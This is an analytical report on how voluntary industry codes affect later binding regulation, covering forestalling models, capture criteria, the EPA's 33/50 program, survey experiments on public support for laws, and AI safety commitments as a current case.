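# Voluntary codes before binding rules: when they build capacity and when they entrench industry

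## What is a voluntary phase, and how can its effects be judged?

A voluntary phase is a period in which firms follow a code or pledge covering conduct that no law yet requires. Governments often begin this way with a new or contested problem, and only some go on to pass binding rules. Tobacco, chemicals, online privacy and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have all gone through a voluntary phase. Voluntary programs are especially common in environmental policy. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) puts their number at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Part of their appeal is speed, since officials can often set one up without waiting for a legislature. Firms also like being free to choose the cheapest way to meet a program's aims.

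People disagree about how a voluntary phase affects any law that follows. Some think it makes good rules more likely, while others think it lets industry delay rules or shape them to its liking.

### Codes, co-regulation and staged regimes

A code of conduct is a written set of practices that firms say they will follow. An industry may draft the code alone, a government may draft it and invite firms to join, or the two may negotiate the text. A document called a code may or may not be legally binding. *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework* (Terry, 2022), a study of Australian practice, found the term used for everything from unenforced ethical statements to rules imposed by statute.

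Australian government guidance, as described by Terry, classifies these arrangements by the government's role. Under self-regulation, industry writes the rules and enforces them on its own. Under quasi-regulation, the government pushes firms to comply but doesn't pass a law. A voluntary phase can take either form. The AI safety commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 fit the description of quasi-regulation.

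Co-regulation is different because it is backed by a statute. Industry drafts some or all of the rules, and a public authority approves or enforces them. The EU's institutions agreed on a similar definition in *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (European Parliament, 2003), under which a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as firms or associations, with reaching them. The institutions ruled out both co-regulation and self-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices are at stake. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, modelled on financial regulation, in which the industry would write binding safety rules under government oversight.

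A staged regime starts with a voluntary phase and later moves to binding rules. Sometimes the move is planned. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited firms in the early 1990s to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, it had already announced that it would regulate most of them under the Clean Air Act. Such a rule is a backstop, meaning a credible binding rule that will apply if the voluntary phase fails or when it ends. In other cases, governments pass binding rules only after something has gone wrong. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford, gives the example of Pennsylvania, which passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people.

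Many regimes are harder to classify while they are still running, because it is unclear whether binding rules will follow. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the companies that made the 2023 commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but that wording gives no date. The accord that President Trump and a group of AI executives signed in September 2026 is even less definite. Its only words on a binding stage, quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, are that codifying the steps "may make sense" over time. Firms' expectations matter for judging results, because a firm that knows a rule is coming has reason to prepare for it, whereas a firm that expects none may be counting on the code to prevent one.

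### Two rival claims

The fullest case for starting with voluntary practice is Kathryn Gordon's *Rules for the Global Economy* (1999), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Gordon argued that voluntary and binding systems draw on the same two resources, consensus and expertise, and that voluntary efforts can build up both.

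Consensus matters because enforcement alone cannot make people comply with a law. Gordon cites research showing that American taxpayers pay far more than the size of the fines and the odds of being caught would explain. Many pay because they think it right or because people around them expect it. Without such agreement, a law costs too much to enforce, and officials ignore it or apply it selectively. Expertise matters because much corporate misconduct comes from error and ignorance. In workplace safety, the studies Gordon draws on found that outcomes depended heavily on the level and type of inspection, but not on the level of fines. Useful inspection requires people who know how record-keeping, training and auditing work in a particular trade, and firms, consultants and campaign groups acquire some of that knowledge when they try to make a code work. Gordon therefore suggests that voluntary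 efforts "may serve as precursors" to formal rules.

Gordon's evidence supports a more cautious version of this. In a sample of codes from the clothing industry, all made a public commitment on child labour, but only about half made one on freedom of association. According to Gordon, child labour in factories was already so unacceptable in OECD countries that most employers there would not consider it. The codes may therefore have reflected an existing consensus more than they created one. The evidence on methods is stronger, because anti-bribery codes had converged on record-keeping, compliance offices and channels for whistle-blowers, which lawmakers could later write into law.

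Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, applies the same reasoning to AI. In this account, a company first writes an internal policy, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI developer Anthropic. Governments then gather companies around shared goals, the practices that prove workable become industry best practice, and legislators can codify them and add to them. Airlines similarly adopted technical standards through their associations, and those standards later became the basis for federal aviation rules. A code can also acquire legal weight before any statute exists, because courts often consider common industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent.

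But Wildeford only partly supports voluntary commitments. Companies can withdraw from a pledge whenever they like, and competition gives each of them a reason to cut corners if it expects the others to. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, but there may be less time for AI. A severe enough accident would also leave no chance to learn from it. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a good beginning and that governments must prepare to go further.

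The opposing claim is that a voluntary phase gives industry time and influence. Linda Griffin (2023) argued along these lines in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, weeks after the first White House commitments. Griffin, who runs public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, saw the companies' conduct as the same "deflection" that large technology firms had practised for 30 years, and as an attempt to control the market for a new technology. Large companies had dominated the talks, Griffin wrote, while universities and civil society groups were largely absent. Griffin's complaint was more about control than delay. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made an outright charge of delay when they called the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic", but those forums were closed-door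 meetings and produced no code. More recently, Tom Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the September accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

None of these writers tested how voluntary practice affected later law. Gordon examined the content and management of codes, and Griffin argued from experience with the internet and social media. Their two claims also conflict less directly than they first appear to, because Gordon's is about how much knowledge and agreement exist at the end of the voluntary phase, while Griffin's is about who is in control by then.

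### What to look for

The claims that a voluntary phase builds capacity and that it entrenches industry are easier to check when broken into parts that leave evidence. Capacity here means what a regulator needs to regulate well, and entrenchment means a lasting gain for industry from the voluntary phase.

| | Sign | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity** | Norms | Firms, critics and officials come to agree on what firms should do |
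| | Measuring methods | Outsiders can repeat the tests or audits, and a regulator could adopt them |
| | Data | A public body holds performance records, including some from before the code and from firms outside it |
| | Public staff and institutions | Officials have the skill, budget and access to check what firms report |
| **Entrenchment** | Delay | Binding rules arrive later than they otherwise would, and opponents cite the code as a reason to wait |
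| | Dilution | The eventual law asks for less than legislators would otherwise have required |
| | Authorship | The law takes its definitions, thresholds or tests from industry's text |
| | Legal preemption | A higher-level law overrides or forbids stricter rules by lower-level governments |

The fourth sign of capacity deserves particular attention because most of the expertise that Gordon describes developed in companies, consulting and auditing firms, and campaign groups. A government can hire or borrow these experts, but until it does, the regulator lacks their knowledge. Some of these signs are also hard to measure. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) point out that when a program is meant to change business culture and relations between business and government, an evaluator must first find a suitable measure of that goal and then work out whether the program achieved it.

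A single voluntary phase can show signs from both halves of the table. ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental effects, began as a voluntary standard, and government experts sat on the committees that defined the series it belongs to. The EU later recognised it within its own environmental audit scheme, which gave public authorities a working method. But Gordon also reports that private auditing firms, which sell services under such standards, have at times acted as vested interests in bodies like ISO. AI shows a similar mixture. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the leading AI laboratories have built more safety infrastructure than any law required, including testing protocols and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The same laboratories design the commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria.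 If a legislature copied those criteria into law, it would gain a measuring method written by industry.

### When influence amounts to capture

Authorship by industry does not necessarily harm anyone, since firms often know best which test will work. Calling it regulatory capture is a stronger accusation, and writers differ on how strong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition counts almost all successful lobbying as capture.

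Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher bar. For them capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should supply three things:

- an account of the public interest in the matter, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
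- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry benefits from a rule, or that it had a motive, is not enough to meet the test. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission could be made useful to the railroads because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter, which scholars have long cited as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, a company memo that recommends a voluntary code as a way to hold off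 legislation is good evidence of intent, but someone still has to show that the code held legislation off and that the public lost by it.

Carpenter and Moss draw two further distinctions that are useful for voluntary codes. The first is between firms obtaining regulation to keep competitors out, which worried early theorists, and "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation weaker than would best serve the public interest. They include preemption among the tools of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. The second distinction is between weak capture, where the public is still better off with the compromised rule than with none, and strong capture, where it would be better off with no rule or with a complete replacement.

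Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent may leave some real capture undetected, but they think careless accusations are currently the more common mistake. Entrenchment is a broader term than capture because it requires no intent. If legislators lose interest in a problem because a code seems to have dealt with it, industry may gain years of delay that it never sought.

### Compared with what?

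Every judgment about delay, dilution or benefit depends on a guess about what would have happened without the code. The EPA's program for the 17 chemicals shows how much that guess matters. The agency named the program 33/50 for its targets of a 33 percent cut by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995. It ended the program in 1996 and announced that releases had fallen by half.

The agency measured that fall from 1988, though it launched the program only in 1990, so it also counted cuts made before the program existed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether firms would have reduced their emissions anyway. An earlier study by the same pair, summarised by Coglianese and Nash, found that firms had made most of the reductions before the program began. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when the analysis excluded two ozone-depleting substances that a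 binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol, already required firms to phase out. Other studies did find that the program had an effect, and one attributed a cut of about 28 percent to it over its first three years.

Even if everyone agreed on the figure, whether the program was a good idea would depend on what the alternative was. A modest cut is a gain if the alternative was no rule at all, but it could be a loss if the alternative was a strict standard a few years sooner. Critics and defenders of a code often have different alternatives in mind.

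Comparing members with non-members can mislead because the two groups differ from the start. Coglianese and Nash report that firms in voluntary programs tend to be larger, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation than firms that stay out. Their managers may also care more about the environment. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, a summary of work at the research institute Resources for the Future, calls this self-selection a major difficulty in evaluating any voluntary program. If firms join because they already know of cheap ways to cut emissions, their later progress will make the program look more effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for such differences when they have data on both groups from before the program began, but governments rarely collect these data.

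A code's effects on legislation are harder to judge, because researchers cannot observe what law the same country would have passed without the code. Where nearly every large firm signs, they cannot make even the flawed comparison with non-members. They then have to rely on similar jurisdictions that legislated at different times, drafts of bills from before and after a code appeared, and documents in which companies or officials recorded what they expected the code to do.

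## Why would firms accept rules that no law requires?

Some firms profit from doing more than the law requires. Cutting waste can lower costs, and some customers will pay more for a cleaner product. The economist Thomas Lyon doubted that either motive explains much. His article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), in the magazine *Regulation*, describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent, which saved the company $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to run similar projects, and none accepted. They may simply not have wanted an environmental group inside, but the episode suggests that savings alone don't persuade many firms.

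Innes and Sam (2008) mention three other reasons: avoiding future liability for pollution, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer government inspections. Lyon thought most corporate environmentalism was profitable because it gave firms a chance to influence regulation. Economists have studied one form of this influence in some detail. It is called forestalling, and it means using voluntary action to reduce the demand for law.

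### The forestalling model

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett give the most developed account in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000). Their model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Members of the public then see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the balance of pressure determines how much more the law requires. Finally, the firms make and sell their products under whatever limits now apply.

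Campaigning takes the public time and money, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them, agree on a remedy and pay for lobbying. Firms are fewer and can more easily work out what a rule would cost them, so Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can organize at no cost.

A voluntary cut reaches the public without any of this expense, so people will settle for a smaller cut than a law would bring. Firms take advantage of the gap by offering just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost. In a simplified form, the condition is:

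B(law) − B(v) ≤ C

Here v is the amount of pollution that firms cut voluntarily, B(v) is the value of that cut to the public, B(law) is the value of the cut that a law would require, and C is the full cost to the public of campaigning for the law. The left side is therefore what the public would gain by replacing the voluntary cut with the legal one. If that gain is no larger than C, a campaign would leave people no better off, so they don't start one. Firms look for the smallest v that meets this condition and offer it if it costs them less than fighting the law and then obeying it.

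### A worked example

In a hypothetical industry, a law would require 10 units of abatement (pollution cuts), each worth 16 to the public, so B(law) is 160. Abating v units costs the industry v squared, so obeying the law would cost it 100. A campaign costs the public 40.

The condition becomes 160 − 16v ≤ 40, so v must be at least 7.5. Firms therefore offer 7.5 units, which costs them 56.25 instead of 100. The public gets 120, the same as it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign.

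The table shows what happens to the offer when the campaign or the law changes.

| Case | Value of the law to the public | Cost of a campaign | Units firms must offer | Cost to industry | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 160 | 40 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 120 |
| Campaigning becomes harder | 160 | 100 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 60 |
| The law is poorly aimed | 100 | 40 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 60 |
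| Campaigning costs as much as the law is worth | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A voluntary phase can move an industry from one row to another. If a code persuades politicians that the problem is under control, campaigners have to spend more to win a law. If that cost rises from 40 to 100, firms need to offer only half as much, and the public gets 60 instead of 120. This is the simplest form of entrenchment. Researchers have used experiments to test whether codes reduce public demand for law.

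A code can also work in the public's favour. Suppose legislators know so little about the sources of the pollution that any law they wrote would be poorly aimed and worth only 100. If reporting under the code supplies the missing data, the value of the law rises to 160, and the required offer rises from 3.75 units to 7.5. The public gains even though no law passes, because firms now have to match a better law.

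So the same weak offer of 3.75 units can come from an expensive campaign or from a poorly aimed law. Someone who sees only the code can't tell which, and the remedies differ. Industry in this example also has a reason to withhold its data, since the improvement in the law raises its costs by about 42.

### What the full model adds

In the full model, unlike the simplified condition, voluntary cuts change what a law would require. People with cleaner air lobby less hard for further improvement, while firms that have made the cheap cuts resist the expensive ones more strongly. The further cut required by law shrinks as a result, but by less than the voluntary cut, so the total cut is larger than if firms had done nothing. In the example, a campaign that began after firms had cut 7.5 units would end with a total cut of more than 10 units.

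This means that firms have to offer more than 7.5 units to keep the public from campaigning. It also means that the public ends up better off than under a law with no voluntary action before it, which is the paper's most surprising result. This result holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Maxwell and colleagues also acknowledge that the public could lose if self-regulation weakened the public's ability to threaten a campaign. Critics of voluntary codes believe that this happens, so the model can't settle their disagreement with defenders.

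Another assumption is that firms can't go back on their offer. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind a company that builds cleaner equipment or signs away the right to clear-cut a forest. A written policy is much easier to reverse. If a firm can drop it after the campaign ends, the public has accepted less than it thought, and the model leaves out this possibility.

Firms also face a free-rider problem, because each would like its rivals to pay for the voluntary cut while it enjoys the freedom from regulation. Some cooperation survives because a firm may realise that its own contribution decides whether a campaign begins. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, similarly concluded that in an industry facing a threatened emissions tax, some firms still had reason to join an agreement while others stayed out. But firms can forestall regulation in more situations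 if they coordinate, so Maxwell and colleagues favour an antitrust policy that lets competitors coordinate on pollution.

They conclude that public funding for consumer advocates can help when campaigning is so expensive that firms offer nothing. But if campaigning becomes too cheap, firms may find that no offer they can afford will satisfy the public. The firms then give up on voluntary action and fight, and both sides pay for a political contest they could have avoided.

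The model cannot explain a code followed by a law, which is its most important limitation for the study of staged regimes. Firms in the model either offer enough to prevent a law or offer nothing. A firm that expects to lose the political fight gains nothing by cutting early, because the law would only build on what it had already done. In reality, many voluntary phases end in legislation. One explanation is that the cost of campaigning falls unexpectedly, perhaps after an accident or a leak of company documents, and the firms' earlier offer is no longer enough to prevent a law. Firms may also have joined the code for one of the other reasons, such as avoiding liability.

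### Does a stronger threat bring more voluntary action?

Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on the 17 chemicals that the EPA's 33/50 program covered, using data for US states from 1987 to 1992. They reasoned that campaigning is easier where an organization already exists, so they measured the threat of regulation by membership per head in two environmental groups. Since pollution may affect who joins such groups or where members live, the researchers first estimated membership from education, voting and other characteristics of each state. States with higher estimated membership released less of the chemicals per dollar of goods shipped.

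The finding fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that managers and workers in those states cared more about pollution. Maxwell and colleagues described all 17 chemicals as unregulated, although the Montreal Protocol covered two of them.

Their second piece of evidence comes from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of emissions created by a 1986 law. The register made it much easier for campaigners to learn what each plant released, so in the model it should have led to larger voluntary cuts. Releases did fall by 38 to 51 percent, depending on the class of chemical, after reporting began in 1987. But nobody had collected comparable data before then, so the fall may have begun earlier.

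### Bargaining with a regulator

In the forestalling model, firms make an offer and the public responds, without negotiating. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli added a regulator who bargains with the polluter while a legislature may or may not pass a law. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it no more than the law would, after allowing for the chance that the law never passes. The regulator will accept any agreement at least as good as what it could expect from waiting for the legislature.

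The earlier illustration shows how much the threat of a law matters. Suppose the regulator counts the firm's costs as well as the public's benefits, and abatement costs the same with or without a law. If the law is certain to pass, the firm will agree to as many as 10 units, and the regulator will insist on at least 6. If the law has only a one-in-four chance of passing, the firm will agree to at most 5 units, and the regulator will accept as little as 1. Where they end up within each range depends on their bargaining power. The best outcome for the two sides together is 8 units, where one more unit costs as much as it is worth, but the firm will not agree to that many under the weaker threat.

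These numbers leave out what firms save by choosing their own methods. That saving widens the range, but it also means that both parties should always be able to find a deal they prefer to the law, so it is hard to explain with this model why talks fail. The model also assumes that signing an agreement doesn't change the chance of legislation. This second weakness matters more for a voluntary phase that lasts for years, because if an agreement makes legislators lose interest, the regulator will have less bargaining power when it is time to renew.

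### When one firm moves first

A single company, as well as a whole industry, may have its own reasons to forestall regulation by acting early. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, studied a market with two firms, one of which sells a cleaner or otherwise better product. A regulator is about to set a minimum standard. If the better firm can commit to a level of quality beforehand, the regulator sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and society as a whole loses.

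When two firms sell products of similar quality, they have to compete harder on price. A strict minimum standard for the weaker firm would therefore normally push the leader to improve its own product to stay ahead. If the leader has already fixed its quality, it won't respond this way, and the regulator gains less from being strict. The leader's early move thus helps to lower the standard, and the public may admire the company for exceeding it.

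The chemical company DuPont is an example of the opposite effect. According to Lyon, DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, the company volunteered to end production by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in replacement chemicals and gained more than any competitor.

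DuPont's promise gave governments a believable sign that the change was affordable. In the model of Lutz and colleagues, a promise cannot give such a sign because the regulator already knows what quality costs. If a leading firm moves early, the result may therefore be a stricter rule when officials are unsure about costs and the firm would benefit from it. Companies that have already cut their emissions may likewise want a law that rewards them. Alcoa, an aluminium producer that had cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5 percent below their 1990 level, decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation.

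### Activists, regulators and delay

Timing plays little part in these models, although delay is one of the main complaints against voluntary codes. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model a firm, an activist group and a regulator over time. The activists can launch a boycott, the regulator can impose a rule, and the firm can end either threat by regulating itself. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs in their model, but it also causes delay. Because making and enforcing a rule is expensive, a regulator who hopes the firm will act has a reason to wait.

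The effect of activism depends on whether the regulator is active. Where no regulator will step in, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and being able to pressure firms directly helps activists at the firms' expense. Where the regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent public rules. Activists' ability to pressure firms then benefits the firms and harms the activists, who would have done better to leave the matter to the government. Egorov and Harstad think this could help explain why self-regulation and activism are more common in the United States and public regulation is more common in Europe.

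In this account, a rule can come late even if nobody deceives the regulator. The account applies best to companies whose customers can stop buying. It would apply poorly to a little-known chemical producer that sells only to other manufacturers.

### Regulators who learn from the industry

The models so far also assume that a government knows how to write the law it threatens. Nolan McCarty dropped that assumption in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over an industry, but the agency can learn about the effects of different policies only by monitoring how firms regulate themselves.

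McCarty found that regulation moves closer to what the firm wants as the subject becomes more complex. This can happen even when the agency is honest and diligent, because it knows the policies near the firm's own practice best and would have less knowledge to act on if it moved away from them.

A second result is that the firm invests less in self-regulation when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that officials will use its work against it. The data in the worked example created the same problem by improving the threatened law and increasing the required offer. A demanding regulator may therefore learn much less from a voluntary phase than a sympathetic one would.

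That conclusion is bleak for anyone who hopes codes will build public capacity, but it depends on the agency having nowhere else to learn. McCarty's model would not capture the effect of a government hiring experts, running its own tests or borrowing methods from another country. It also suggests a reason to make such investments, since an agency with its own knowledge can depart from industry practice without guessing.

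### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists have made a broader argument about the "shadow of hierarchy", which Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *Self-Regulation by Associations*, describe as a credible threat of legislation, executive intervention or court rulings. In its strong form, the argument is that industries will regulate themselves, and do it well, only under such a threat. Héritier and Eckert studied waste recycling in the European plastics and paper industries, asking whether an industry association always needs the threat or needs it only when its members disagree about who should bear the costs. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), they concluded that the threat of legislation did make firms willing to regulate themselves.

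American experience suggests that a voluntary program can begin without any such threat. According to Lyon, US agencies tend to create voluntary programs after political resistance has ruled out something stronger. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993 and abandoned it by June. Later that year it launched a climate plan made up of subsidies and voluntary programs. Lyon considers the programs' results modest at best, so they don't contradict the claim that good results require a threat. But they reverse the order of events in the forestalling model, because industry defeated the tax before it got the voluntary programs. Lyon adds that firms have more reason to fight the next proposal if they expect a voluntary program to follow its defeat.

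A credible threat can also do damage. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied attempts to agree on a standard freight container for transport within Europe. European pallets fit badly in international containers, and truck, train and ship operators had developed many incompatible alternatives. In the mid-1990s, firms that combined road and rail transport began working on common designs through CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on two containers, which could hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25.

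In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed up the process by proposing to recognise the designs as official standards and hinting that it might later require or subsidise their use. The industry took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing legislation. According to the shadow-of-hierarchy argument, the threat should have worked, but Meyer reports that the process began to fail immediately afterwards.

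Meyer attributes the failure to the threat, which politicized what had been a technical process. The designs suited the road and rail operators who had written them, but water operators would have preferred narrower containers. Operators could ignore a voluntary standard they disliked, but the prospect of a compulsory one gave them a reason to fight it. This is a single case, and the failure may also be partly due to the Commission never saying exactly what it would do.

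The case nevertheless exposes the forestalling model's assumption that all firms are identical and a law would hurt each of them equally. Under that assumption, the threat of a law unites the industry behind a code. But the Commission was threatening to impose a standard that some firms had written and others disliked. A threatened law is more likely to encourage cooperation if every major firm would prefer the code to that law. Some governments have tried to ensure this by preparing a stricter rule in advance.

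## Do voluntary codes weaken demand for law?

In the forestalling model, a voluntary cut prevents a law because people who see it decide a campaign is no longer worth the effort. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people react this way by describing hypothetical voluntary programs to three groups that can press for environmental rules: activists, ordinary voters and government officials.

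### The experiments on activists, voters and officials

According to the supplement by Malhotra and colleagues, one sample of activists consisted of 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The other consisted of 1,722 people who had signed an online petition urging Congress to act on climate change. The voters were 1,708 American adults, whose answers the researchers weighted to match the national population. Two samples of officials, 923 people in 2015 and 608 in 2016, included mayors, council members, legislators and their staff.

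The survey covered six possible federal laws. Five were bans on genetically modified foods, plastic food and drink containers, a class of insecticides that may kill bees, wind turbines in places where birds might be at risk, and the sale of bluefin tuna. The sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Each activist answered questions about three of these laws and each voter about two, chosen at random.

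Respondents first read an argument for the law and an argument against it, then said whether the government should adopt it. They answered again after being told to suppose that companies had voluntarily done more than the government required, and a third time after the researchers changed the share of companies taking part.

Each program involved either all the companies in the industry or half of them, and the companies agreed to either a demanding target or a modest one. In the car program, for example, the demanding target was 50 miles per gallon and the modest one was 40, which the researchers chose because it was close to the existing federal standard.

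The table shows how far each program moved activists' support for the law, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives ranges because the researchers calculated the effect separately for the first, second and third law each person considered.

| Program | Change among Audubon affiliates | Change among petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, demanding | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies, modest | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
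| Half the companies, demanding | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, modest | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

Even among committed environmentalists, a modest program had more than half the effect of a demanding one if every company joined. An industry that wanted only to avoid a law would therefore have little reason to offer more than a modest program. Voters and officials also became less willing to support the stricter law, and again the effect was strongest when all companies took part. In the first sample of officials, the effect varied little between local, state and federal government.

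Full membership probably matters because a law can reach companies that refuse to join a code. If every company has joined, a law seems to add less. This makes the free-rider problem more serious for industry, because a few companies that stay out can deprive the others of most of the political benefit.

The table probably understates the effect of partial programs, because half the respondents read about the full-industry program first and gave the half-industry version almost no credit by comparison. Among Audubon affiliates who read about the half-industry version first, support fell by 6 points if it was demanding and by 3 if it was modest. People usually hear about a real code without a more complete one to compare it with, so these figures may be the better guide. In an earlier working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported an effect "only when nearly all companies" joined.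 In the published article, they claim only that the effect was strongest when all companies did.

### When corporate action raises support for a law

David Dana and Janice Nadler, two law professors, reached a different result in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019). They point out that when a company changes its practices, people might conclude that the private sector has the problem in hand, or they might realise for the first time that the problem calls for regulation. In two studies, they found that announcing such a change can increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on the listener's political orientation.

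The findings may conflict largely because the researchers had different laws in mind. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programs, while Dana and Nadler were interested in laws requiring the practice that companies had already adopted. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the wider project, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. Its customers could then reasonably be more likely to support a ban on cages, since the company has shown that the change is affordable and a law would only make its competitors follow.

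Both results could therefore hold for one industry. A code might reduce support for anything stricter than itself while increasing support for a law that copies it. In a staged regime, this would make a binding stage more likely, but the law would tend to stay at the level industry had chosen. Neither team tested this directly. Malhotra and colleagues did not ask whether respondents wanted the voluntary program made compulsory, so some of those who turned against a ban may have wanted a milder law.

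*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 57 percent support for banning local data centers. Support fell to 38 percent when the pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative, but only 6 percent of voters wanted data centers with no AI rules. Someone who saw only the fall in support for the ban could easily mistake it for a loss of interest in regulation.

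The share of companies taking part probably matters too, but it cannot explain the whole difference. Many real programs cover only a small part of an industry or resource. Dana and Nadler cite an estimate that private certification systems govern 14 percent of the world's temperate rainforests and 7 percent of its fisheries. When coverage is that low, people have an obvious reason to want a law that covers the rest. Yet when Malhotra and colleagues described programs that covered half an industry, support for the law stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas Dana and Nadler found an increase.

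What people learn from the announcement may explain some of the rest. Respondents in the Malhotra experiments had just read a summary of the problem, so news of a voluntary program told them mainly that companies were dealing with it. People who have barely thought about an issue may instead be persuaded by a company's decision to act that the issue is serious. The effect could be greater if the company also endorses a law, and Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements when informing the public. The companies in the Malhotra scenarios took no position on the law. The public learns something different when an industry adopts a code while lobbying against legislation than when it asks the government to make the code binding.

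### From survey answers to legislation

The experiments show that a voluntary program can change what people say about a law minutes later. Whether it changes the law depends partly on how much support the law had at first. If a program lowers support from 80 percent to 60 percent, a majority still favors the law, but an equal drop from 60 percent would leave only 40 percent in favor. Even then, legislators may ignore majority opinion on a subject that few voters care about.

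Respondents also had to suppose that every car company had agreed to the new target, and they weren't told that companies sometimes abandon such promises. A real code would face criticism from campaigners, and news of broken commitments might reverse its effect on public opinion. But it would also last for years, during which legislators can move on to other problems. A single survey could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a long voluntary phase.

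The officials' answers are more relevant to legislation, but few of these officials could have voted on the six laws in question, which were all federal. Local officials made up 76 percent of the first sample and 80 percent of the second, and only about 36 people in the second sample worked at the federal level. Of the officials invited, 9 percent completed the first survey and 6 percent the second. These results are a poor basis for predicting how Congress would behave, but they do suggest that people in government are open to the same reassurance as voters.

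### Did joining 33/50 bring fewer inspections?

The EPA's 33/50 program offers better evidence of what officials do, though it concerns the enforcement of existing law rather than support for a new one. The EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. The agency told companies that joining would bring "no relief from normal enforcement attention."

Innes and Sam checked this promise against Clean Air Act inspection records from 1989 to 1995 for 1,257 plants owned by 319 manufacturing companies. Before the program took effect, participants' plants were more likely than other plants to be inspected in a given year. Afterwards the gap nearly closed. Enforcement actions, which range from a notice of violation to a lawsuit, became more common for both groups but rose less among participants.

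| Share of plants affected in an average year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, participants | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspections, non-participants | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement actions, participants | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement actions, non-participants | 6.1% | 10.6% |

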